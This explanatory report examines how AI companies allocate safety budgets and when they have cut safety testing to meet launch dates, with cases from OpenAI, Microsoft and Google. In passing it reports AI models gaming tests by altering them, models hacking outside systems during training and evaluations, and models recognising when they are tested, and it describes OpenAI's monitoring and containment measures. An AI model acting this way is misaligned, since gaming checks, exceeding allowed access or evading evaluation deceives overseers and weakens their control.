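# Safety budgets at AI companies: why they are cut when models run late, and how they can be protected

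## What is a safety budget, and how much do AI companies spend?

A safety budget is the money, computing power, staff and calendar time that an artificial intelligence (AI) company gives to safety work. This work includes alignment research (getting a model to behave as its developers intend and to stay responsive to human oversight), tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, monitoring of models in use, and security. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make models able to do more. Frontier companies, whose models are at or near the highest capability reached so far, do both. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a little about what they spend on safety.

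Both kinds of work draw on the same chips and the same small pool of researchers. Anthropic called safety efforts "resource-intensive" in the draft prospectus for its planned public share sale, and told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). It also told them that new models drive its revenue. A company whose next model is late therefore has a commercial reason to make up the lost time, and its safety teams hold some of the resources that would help. Outsiders can't easily establish whether companies take those resources, partly because they seldom know how large the safety budget was to begin with.

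### How a company makes a frontier model

Development begins with pre-training. Engineers feed vast amounts of text and other data to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the network predicts well what comes next. A run can use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Safety work at this stage is small compared with the run itself. Staff filter dangerous material out of the data, protect the model's files from theft, and may test early versions for abilities that appeared sooner than expected.

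Post-training turns the result into something people can use. The company trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the alignment work happens during post-training, and many alignment failures do too, because a model can learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* gives the example of an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) that is asked to fix a program until it passes its tests and alters the tests instead.

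Training itself can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should run without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. These precautions require engineers and chips long before there is a product to test.

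Safety testing overlaps with post-training and continues after it. Evaluators measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold when testers attack them. A passing result is harder to trust than it used to be because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Anthropic described this in its draft prospectus as "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety.

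Safety work is spread across a model's development and use. OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, internal deployment (in which employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment to customers. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. After public release, safety staff run the filters, look for misuse and investigate incidents for as long as the model is in service. Monitoring mostly uses computing power, while a careful evaluation may mostly require weeks of work by a few specialists.

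### What a cut can look like

Money pays for salaries, outside testers and computing bills. More than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion, went on capacity to train and run models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its staff is small relative to its revenue. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes from the company's public filing a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026 and revenue of $35 billion over the preceding year. Compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs models, is usually counted in chip-hours. Calendar time, which doesn't appear in company accounts, is the weeks between a finished model and its launch, plus any weeks in which training stops so that safeguards can catch up.

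A company can cut one part of its safety budget while increasing another. For example, it can hire safety researchers but make them wait for chips, or double the testers' chips but halve the time they have to use them.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows that the parts of a safety budget can change separately. The company added calendar time by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models that it meant to deploy, explaining that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its own standards, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also shifted resources towards safety. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra, its strongest model, into higher-security environments because early evidence pointed to critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the allocation of chips to Astra-class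 models fell by 59.2%, while other model classes gained 17.2%, taking up about 85% of what Astra had lost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A large block of compute can therefore be reassigned within days, but a breakdown by model class does not show how much of it went to safety work, and restricting one model does not guarantee that safety teams get its chips.

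The word "cut" can also mean several things. The simplest is a fall in amount, when safety teams get fewer chip-hours, dollars or people than they had last quarter. Their share of the company's resources can also fall, and in a fast-growing company this can happen while the amount rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. If a safety team's compute doubled in such a year, its share would have halved.

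Whether a falling share for safety matters depends on the work. Monitoring has to grow with the volume of model activity, so a smaller share probably means thinner coverage. But a study of whether a model lies under particular conditions may need no more chips at a large company than at a small one.

A team may also ask for chips to run an experiment and be refused, which leaves its budget at last quarter's amount. Such refusals are routine in research labs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas receive compute, and the podcast Core Memory (2025) describes him ranking some 300 internal projects at a lab of 500 people. Most of those projects cannot rank near the top. A refusal suggests neglect of safety only if safety projects are refused more often than capability projects of similar merit, and one disappointed researcher's complaint cannot establish that.

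A shortened test may be the hardest cut to see from outside, because it doesn't change the company's accounts. A company can keep its evaluators, chips and annual budget but give the evaluators one week with the finished model instead of the four they expected.

### The published figures

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026 that proposes regular public measurements, including one of how compute is allocated. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. This included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The percentage covers only research and development,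 so it excludes compute used to serve customers. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* for Reuters.

Sources disagree about what a second number from the same post, 12%, measures. Soni describes it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out, as do Infobae and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that between 6 and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, and Scripps News used similar wording. That range fits Soni's account, although "monitoring" is too narrow a term because the category includes interpretability. EconoTimes'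 *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) contradicts the others, giving 12% as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven work, which would mean the number doesn't measure safety work. Soni's reading is better supported, but only the 6% figure is safe to use as a measure of Anthropic's safety work overall.

Wang and Soni found that the draft prospectus Reuters reviewed in September did not disclose what Anthropic spends on safety research. The company filed the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It gives compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the July week were typical and all of that sum had gone to research and development, 6% would come to about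 $540 million for the half-year. The actual compute figure for this category must be lower because Anthropic also serves customers, and how much lower depends on the split between customers and research. Salaries would be an additional cost.

Anthropic also disclosed in the public filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company gave up time for safety, which a percentage of spending doesn't measure.

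OpenAI's best-known recent number, 20%, is easy to misread. In August 2026 the company said that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that it will not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Xataka explains that detectors that need little compute scan a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and refer anything suspicious to a series of more capable AI agents. The system covers reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, along with all use of Astra. The 20% applies only to that activity, not to OpenAI's total chips, staff or money, and is unrelated to the company's 2023 pledge to give alignment research 20% of the compute it had then secured. If the monitored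 work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the system would add about 2% to the total.

### Why the figures do not compare

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute during a single week, while OpenAI's is the overhead that monitoring adds to whatever is being monitored. Even if two companies both published a share of research compute, the figures would be comparable only if the companies agreed on what to count, which is the harder problem.

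Much safety work also improves the product. Training that stops a model from ignoring instructions, for example, makes it less dangerous and easier to sell. Suppose three companies each devote 6% of their research compute to work that is plainly about safety and another 10% to work that serves safety and the product equally. A company that follows Anthropic's rule reports 6%, one that splits the mixed work evenly reports 11%, and one that counts all of it reports 16%.

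Safety spending can be defined much more broadly. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that AI has to become more powerful to become safer, a position that The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls a paradox. Someone who accepts this argument could count an entire frontier training run as a safety expense. The argument may be right, since some alignment problems may only appear in strong models. But a definition that includes such training runs can't be used to measure whether a company favored capability work over safety work.

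Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take the opposite approach. They want a definition that could support limits on capability work, and they expect companies to relabel activities to escape those limits. They count doubtful cases as capability work because they think wrongly excluding such work does more harm than wrongly including something harmless. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track what really makes models more capable. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for their purpose but would be a serious omission in a safety budget. Infobae, citing Anthropic's post, notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. Safety research can therefore use a small share of a company's compute but a substantial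 share of its staff, which a count of chip-hours alone would miss.

The companies also take these measurements themselves, and they have reasons to overstate or understate the results. A high safety figure can reassure a public worried about AI, but a company may have reason to claim less in a prospectus. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, monitor measurements like these. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload in chip-hours so that others can check the totals.

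Whether a company cuts safety work shows more in how its safety budget changes than in how large the budget is. If the company keeps its definitions fixed, readers can compare its figures over time, even if the definitions are odd. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly. A second and third measurement would reveal more about cuts than any comparison with OpenAI could, especially if one came from a week when a model was running late.

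## Have AI companies cut safety work to meet a release date?

AI companies have cut safety work to meet a release date at least once. In May 2024, OpenAI ran the safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, in about a week to keep a launch date, and a member of the team responsible later described the timing as "squeezed". Accounts of the launch do not describe the model as behind schedule. OpenAI had picked the date to get ahead of a rival's conference. It is less clear whether a more famous case counts. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very powerful AI. It reportedly gave the team in charge far less, and it closed the team within a year. The people who described that shortfall did not blame a late model.

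Sorting the cases by cause therefore helps. In some, a fixed date forced the cut. In others, the company's work was on time, but it hurried because of a rival or its investors. In still others, managers reorganised or lost faith in a line of research, with no deadline involved. Any of these can shrink a safety budget, but a rule that protects safety work from deadlines would do little if a manager no longer believed in the work.

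Most of the evidence comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, people who had resigned, and the companies' replies. Some of it is still good, especially where a company's own staff admitted something that made the company look bad.

### The Superalignment pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it had no solution to this problem, and gave four years to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work on alignment. Leike said on Twitter that the 20% was "not a small amount", according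 to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch, and OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all told him that it had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

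OpenAI reassessed its budget for dividing chips every quarter, and it gave the team far less than the promised amount. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects, known as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one source said that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

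These refusals matter more than routine ones because the team already had less computing power than OpenAI had publicly promised. The size of the shortfall depends on what the promised 20% meant, which OpenAI apparently never told the team. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. In every case, the percentage applied to the chips secured by July 2023, which would make up a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew.

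In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which reportedly found that the Superalignment team had received 1 to 2% of compute. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos that Sutskever and other OpenAI staff had compiled, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The 1 to 2% figure comes from a short second-hand summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which does not make clear whether it is a share of all OpenAI's compute at the time or of the stock it had in July 2023. The two could differ a good deal, so the figure is only a rough indication that the shortfall was large.

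If the figure is right, it fits the reading in which most of the compute comes at the end. A team that got 1 or 2% in each of three years would have been due 14 to 17% in the fourth. Waiting would also have fitted OpenAI's research plan, in which the heaviest use of compute was to come once the automated researcher existed. The four years run until July 2027, so on a literal reading OpenAI has not yet missed its deadline. This is a weak defence, because the team had experiments it wanted to run and couldn't, nobody had told it that a large allocation was on the way, and OpenAI closed it before the heavy use of compute could begin.

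The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. A few months after his report, it wrote in reply to questions from US senators that it had always meant the commitment for safety efforts "across our company, not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding that commitment. Altman said the same in public.

The original post supports part of this. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute". But the 20% was for the alignment of superintelligence, and the same post described the new team's work as separate from OpenAI's existing work on misuse and the safety of current models. A pledge that covers all safety work is much easier to meet, because testing and monitoring ChatGPT would count towards it. When OpenAI answered the senators' question about compute, it gave no figure for how much it had used under either definition.

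Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of compute grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him within days. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only leader with enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times been "struggling for compute", but he didn't name a model that had received the team's share. The team closed in the week GPT-4o launched, but the timing doesn't establish that GPT-4o received the team's chips.

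There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI underfunded research it had promised to fund. Six people agreed that it did, and the company responded by redefining the promise without giving any numbers. But little evidence shows that a deadline was the cause, and a change in who held power at the company fits the timing better.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI was short of time with GPT-4o, and the launch date came first. The company knew that Google would present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May 2024 and scheduled its own launch for 13 May, according to sources who spoke to Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*.

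The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (in a story republished by the Sun Journal) that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet its launch date. It cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests were the first big trial of OpenAI's new preparedness protocol, which checks models for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. OpenAI had invited its staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers finished in a single week, despite complaints from employees. In 2023, OpenAI and more than a dozen other companies had promised the White House that they would test new models for safety.

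A source told Kahn and colleagues that the testers had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The safety teams asked Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches when they needed it, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the timing could not change.

A representative of the company's preparedness team confirmed the main facts to the Post, so these anonymous complaints call for less caution than usual. He maintained that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he also said it was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team had decided not to do it again.

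He also described some serious precautions. In April, when he saw that time would be tight, he agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders: if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. To make up for the short testing time, the team rehearsed in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators to stand by in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time to do so. The fallback plan was a real safeguard, but it also shows how firm the date was, since a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched but apparently not when.

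OpenAI's representative said the tests had been finished, but a source told Kahn and colleagues that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch and that the safety team's clearance was preliminary. The source also said a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium", and its policy ruled out releasing any model rated "high". If the researcher was right, a longer test might have stopped the launch. OpenAI replied that the later, higher ratings came from a flaw in the tests and that the model had been safe to release. Outsiders can't tell who was right, but with a slower schedule the dispute would at least have happened before the launch.

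OpenAI also denied that Google's conference had set the date, saying that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with its own representative's account, in which a team prepared for weeks around a date it knew was too soon. Another spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company would allow more time in future.

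This is the best documented case of schedule pressure on safety work at an AI company. It does not show that a late model caused the cut, because none of these accounts gives an earlier date that GPT-4o had missed. But the testers were ready to start "the moment we have the model", and because the launch day was fixed, any delay in development would have shortened their week of testing.

### Investors and the launch of o1

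Four months later OpenAI released o1, a model built for reasoning tasks. OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed for a release almost as soon as the model had finished training, largely to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 wasn't ready, and some staff thought it wasn't safe enough, but management overruled them.

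OpenAI normally finishes post-training before it releases a model, but its post-training team was still working on o1 weeks after the launch on 12 September. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, responded that the release had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely.

This account supports the claim that OpenAI released o1 sooner than many of its staff wanted, to impress investors, though much of it rests on one person. Nobody in it says how many days the safety testers had. It doesn't establish that safety work in particular lost time, because the unfinished refinement was meant to make the model more useful as well as safer. The model also wasn't late, since the complaint was that o1 came out too early.

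Kahn and colleagues reported in October 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned within six months. The company's workforce had grown from fewer than 800 to almost 1,800 since November 2023. If OpenAI had replaced none of the researchers who left, their share of the staff would have fallen to roughly a quarter of its earlier level, even without a budget cut. Some of the remaining employees were glad, because they hoped for less conflict without colleagues they considered too academic or too worried about safety to ever release a product.

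Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reported. Her sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous remark, but it establishes a reorganisation and not necessarily a cut, because a company can disband a team either to reduce its work or to move the same people closer to the products.

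### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its most powerful models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that evaluators had six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One current tester called the shorter testing time "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons.

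OpenAI answered that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tests and to evaluations of nearly final models. A program can put thousands of test questions to a model overnight, where GPT-4's testers may have needed weeks, so less time doesn't have to mean less testing. Evaluators who start on a nearly final version also gain time before the launch. But later training can change how a model behaves, so their results may not fully apply to the released version. Automation also helps less with slow work, such as having a biologist spend days trying to get dangerous instructions from a model. And faster testing doesn't resolve the researchers' complaint that some of the tests were no longer rigorous.

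GPT-4 is also an awkward baseline because it is a single model and may have had an unusually long wait before release. The length of its testing did not guarantee a thorough review, either. According to daily.dev, The New Yorker's investigation found that board members considered the internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete.

GPT-4o is the more telling comparison. After squeezing its testing into a week in May 2024, OpenAI said it would allow more time, but within a year its testers again reported having a week or less. The company may have broken its word, or it may have come to believe that automated tests made the extra time unnecessary. Determining which would require knowing what tests OpenAI ran on each model and how much they found, as well as how many days it allowed.

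City AM attributes the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, Musk's AI company. It doesn't identify a model that had fallen behind or a launch date that forced testers to work faster, so this is weaker evidence of schedule pressure than the GPT-4o case, though it suggests a more general habit of shortening tests.

### Microsoft and Google after ChatGPT

Companies other than OpenAI also hurried. Two reports from early 2023 describe how larger firms reacted to ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

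The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, who were later laid off as part of 10,000 job cuts across Microsoft. Platformer had a recording of a meeting that October in which a vice president told the team that the company's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work over six years.

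Competition clearly contributed to this cut, but so did company-wide layoffs. The recording gives outsiders rare direct evidence of hurry at Microsoft. However, the last seven team members lost their jobs in the company-wide round, and the earlier reorganisation moved most of the team to other parts of Microsoft rather than dismissing them. Platformer's account also doesn't tie the cut to a particular late product.

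The New York Times reported in January 2023, based on an internal presentation, that Google had created a fast track for the reviews that check whether its AI technology is fair and ethical. The company also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing products. Google said that it continued to test its AI to make sure it was helpful and safe. A faster review may simply be more efficient, but Google also decided to accept more risk. It did so because a competitor had moved first, so this is again a case of competition rather than a late model.

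### Other explanations

A company-wide shortage of chips may partly explain why OpenAI's Superalignment team went short. Kahn and colleagues reported a post in which Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder, recalled "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1" with Barret Zoph, the head of post-training. Neither man was on the Superalignment team, so capability projects evidently had to fight for chips too. But the shortage explains why OpenAI refused the team extra chips better than it explains why the team didn't receive the core of its allocation. OpenAI had promised that allocation from chips it had already secured, and the purpose of reserving chips is to guarantee a supply during a shortage. Neither Kahn nor his sources say whether OpenAI refused safety teams more often than other teams.

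OpenAI's leaders may also have come to doubt the research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a joint post on safety in which, by Kahn's account, they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about how to make future models safe. If they already thought this way in 2023, they would have had a reason unrelated to any launch to refuse the team's requests. That reason would be legitimate, since a company should be able to drop research that isn't working. But the team's lack of chips may have kept it from producing the results that would have changed their minds. And if OpenAI had lost faith in the plan, it could have said so and withdrawn the pledge. This explanation fits the Superalignment case better than the other alternatives do, but it doesn't apply to GPT-4o, where nobody proposed dropping the tests.

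The witnesses may be biased. Many of OpenAI's best-known critics joined or founded competitors. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei criticised Altman after leaving in 2020. Dario Amodei later cofounded Anthropic, which he runs. Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024, and Sutskever started his own company. Campbell testified in a lawsuit brought by the owner of a rival lab. People in these positions benefit if the public thinks OpenAI is careless. Researchers on any team also tend to think their team deserved more resources.

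OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares, often a large part of their wealth, if they criticised the company in public. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was correcting its paperwork. Employees who believed the threat would have kept quiet, so more people may have had complaints than made them public.

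The strongest evidence doesn't depend on people who left. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team described the time pressure on GPT-4o's tests, the tester who called the 2025 schedule reckless still worked with the company, and anyone can compare the 2023 pledge with OpenAI's later account of it. The bias of former staff is a good reason to discount their general verdicts, such as Leike's remark about shiny products, but it does little to weaken these facts.

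The known cases are also a biased sample. A launch that a company quietly postpones so that its testers can finish makes a poor news story, and the only trace of Murati's earlier delays is a passing remark in an article about her departure. Companies do publicise some delays when it suits them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's training pause of September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". Five of the seven episodes described above happened at OpenAI, where an unusual number of people quarrelled with the management and then spoke to reporters. This doesn't show that Google, Meta or xAI protected their safety teams any better, and it means we can't estimate from these cases how often companies cut safety work to meet a release date.

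## Why does a late model take resources from safety first?

Safety testing comes near the end of a model's development. If earlier stages run late and the launch date doesn't change, less time is left for testing, even if everyone thinks safety is important. Companies may also reward the wrong work, get stuck dealing with emergencies, find a delay too expensive or fear a rival. These causes often act together, but they would leave different traces in a company's records.

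### The last task before a fixed date

Suppose a company plans to launch a model after 24 weeks. Pre-training takes three weeks longer than planned, and the company keeps its date.

| Stage | Planned weeks | Actual weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 12 | 15 |
| Post-training | 6 | 6 |
| Safety testing | 4 | 1 |
| Launch preparation | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

The slip delays the project by 12.5% but takes away 75% of the testers' time. Pre-training is already over when the company has to choose what to shorten. The company can't sell the model without post-training, and launch preparation involves customers and cloud providers who have their own schedules. That leaves only testing to shorten, and a four-week slip would leave no time for it.

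Planners can protect the testers with slack, which is spare time in the plan. With three spare weeks before testing, the same slip would have taken no time from the testers. But slack looks like waste until something goes wrong, and a manager who has promised an early launch will be tempted to remove it.

An AI company can also move chips and engineers from safety work to a late model immediately, because safety researchers train and examine models with much the same tools as capability researchers. Chips that ran an alignment experiment on Monday can run part of a training job on Tuesday. OpenAI's reallocation of August 2026 took about a week. Engineers are harder to move usefully. Fred Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone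 has more colleagues to coordinate with. Moving safety engineers to a late model may therefore fail to speed up its release, and their safety work stops while they are away.

Long-term alignment research isn't scheduled just before a launch, so a late model harms it only by borrowing its people or chips. Final testing is scheduled then, so it can lose time as well as people or chips. It can also run short of time when development goes faster than planned. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models could develop so quickly, with AI doing much of the research, that the company would not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

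To check whether this arithmetic explains real cuts, an outsider would need the planned and actual dates of each stage for perhaps ten models from one company. If it does, testing should be shortest where the earlier stages ran latest, and close to its planned length where the company moved the launch. If testing was just as short on models that were on schedule, the company had decided to test less. The 2025 reports about OpenAI's testers could fit either pattern, because they don't include planned dates.

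### Rewards for shipping

The company in the example could also have stopped pre-training after 12 weeks and launched a somewhat weaker model with four weeks of testing. One reason to expect it to cut the testing instead is that hardly anybody can see how thorough the tests were, whereas the launch date and benchmark scores are public.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of this problem. It addresses why firms so often pay fixed wages, even when they could measure a worker's output well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. Earlier theory had concentrated on risk, since a bonus motivates people but also exposes their income to luck. The paper pointed out that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one affects the others.

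In a simple version, an engineer is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and finds every hour equally tiring, whichever task she does. Her employer needs 30 hours of work on shipping the model and 10 on safety, but can measure only the shipping. With no bonus, she has no reason to object to that division. Now the employer adds a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour's worth of progress on shipping. Moving an hour from safety to shipping earns her *b* and is no more tiring, so she moves all ten, however small *b* is. If the safety work is essential, the employer's best choice is to pay no bonus, even though it can measure shipping perfectly.

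Real engineers care about their work, which makes this result less extreme. Suppose the engineer values safety for its own sake, but values each further hour less, so that after *h* hours one more is worth 200/*h* dollars to her. She stops working on safety when that value falls to the hourly bonus for shipping. She spends 10 hours on safety if the bonus is $20 an hour, and 5 if it is $40. She still does some safety work, but doubling the bonus halves the time she spends on it.

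A late model raises *b*, even at a company that pays no formal bonuses, because praise, promotion and the fear of blame come to depend on the release date. Share ownership can have a similar effect, because employees' wealth depends on a valuation that new models support. Shareholders would also lose from a disaster, but an engineer will rarely think that her extra week of testing affects the share price.

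Rewarding safety work as well is difficult, because a company that rewards completed tests will get many of them, probably quick ones. OpenAI's representative said the team had completed its tests of GPT-4o, but he still thought the process had been poor.

The written criteria for bonuses and promotions would be good evidence of whether rewards cause these cuts, particularly if a company changed the criteria and kept records of how its staff spent their time. Researchers could also compare safety teams whose managers are responsible for the launch date with safety teams whose managers aren't. If both lost the same number of hours when a model ran late, the rewards would probably not be the cause.

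### Prevention and firefighting

In several of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, a testing partner left models connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access, and the models got into real computer systems outside the test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. It does not link the mistake to a deadline. Checking the connection beforehand would have prevented the incident, but probably nobody would have thanked the person who checked, because there would have been no incident to notice.

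*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines the same difficulty in ordinary businesses, most of which got disappointing results from well-known methods of improving their operations. A team that is behind can work harder on today's output or spend time on maintenance and better methods. Working harder raises output immediately, whereas improvement lowers it at first because it takes people away from production. Skipping improvement therefore looks like a success until equipment and methods decay, output falls and the pressure rises again. *The Capability Trap* applies the idea to the collapse of a bridge in Minnesota and to American health care.

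The delay also misleads managers. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman studied one firm's attempts to improve two core processes. The most important factors were how managers explained poor performance and the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the benefit. A manager who thinks staff aren't working hard enough will push them harder. The staff then stop doing maintenance, so output rises in the short run, and the manager concludes that they weren't working hard enough before.

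In a separate 2001 paper on firefighting in product development, Repenning showed how a single overload can become permanent. In a simple example with invented numbers, a safety team has 20 person-weeks each quarter. It handles emergencies with released models first and spends the remaining time preparing for the next model, for instance by building automated tests. With no preparation, the team would face 24 person-weeks of emergencies the next quarter, and each week of preparation prevents a week and a half of them. The team can stay in balance by spending 8 weeks on preparation and 12 on emergencies.

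Then the company takes two weeks from preparation, once, for a late launch. Emergencies rise to 15 weeks the next quarter, which leaves only 5 for preparation. They take up 16.5 weeks the quarter after that, then 18.75. Within a year of the launch they reach about 22 weeks, which is more than the whole team can handle and leaves no time for preparation.

Whether the team recovers depends on how effective its preparation is. If there would be 16 weeks of emergencies without any preparation, and each week of preparation prevented only half a week of them, the team would start from the same balance but recover from the same loan. Emergencies would rise to 13 weeks, then fall to 12.5 and back towards 12. So managers should be most careful about borrowing from safety teams whose preventive work is most effective.

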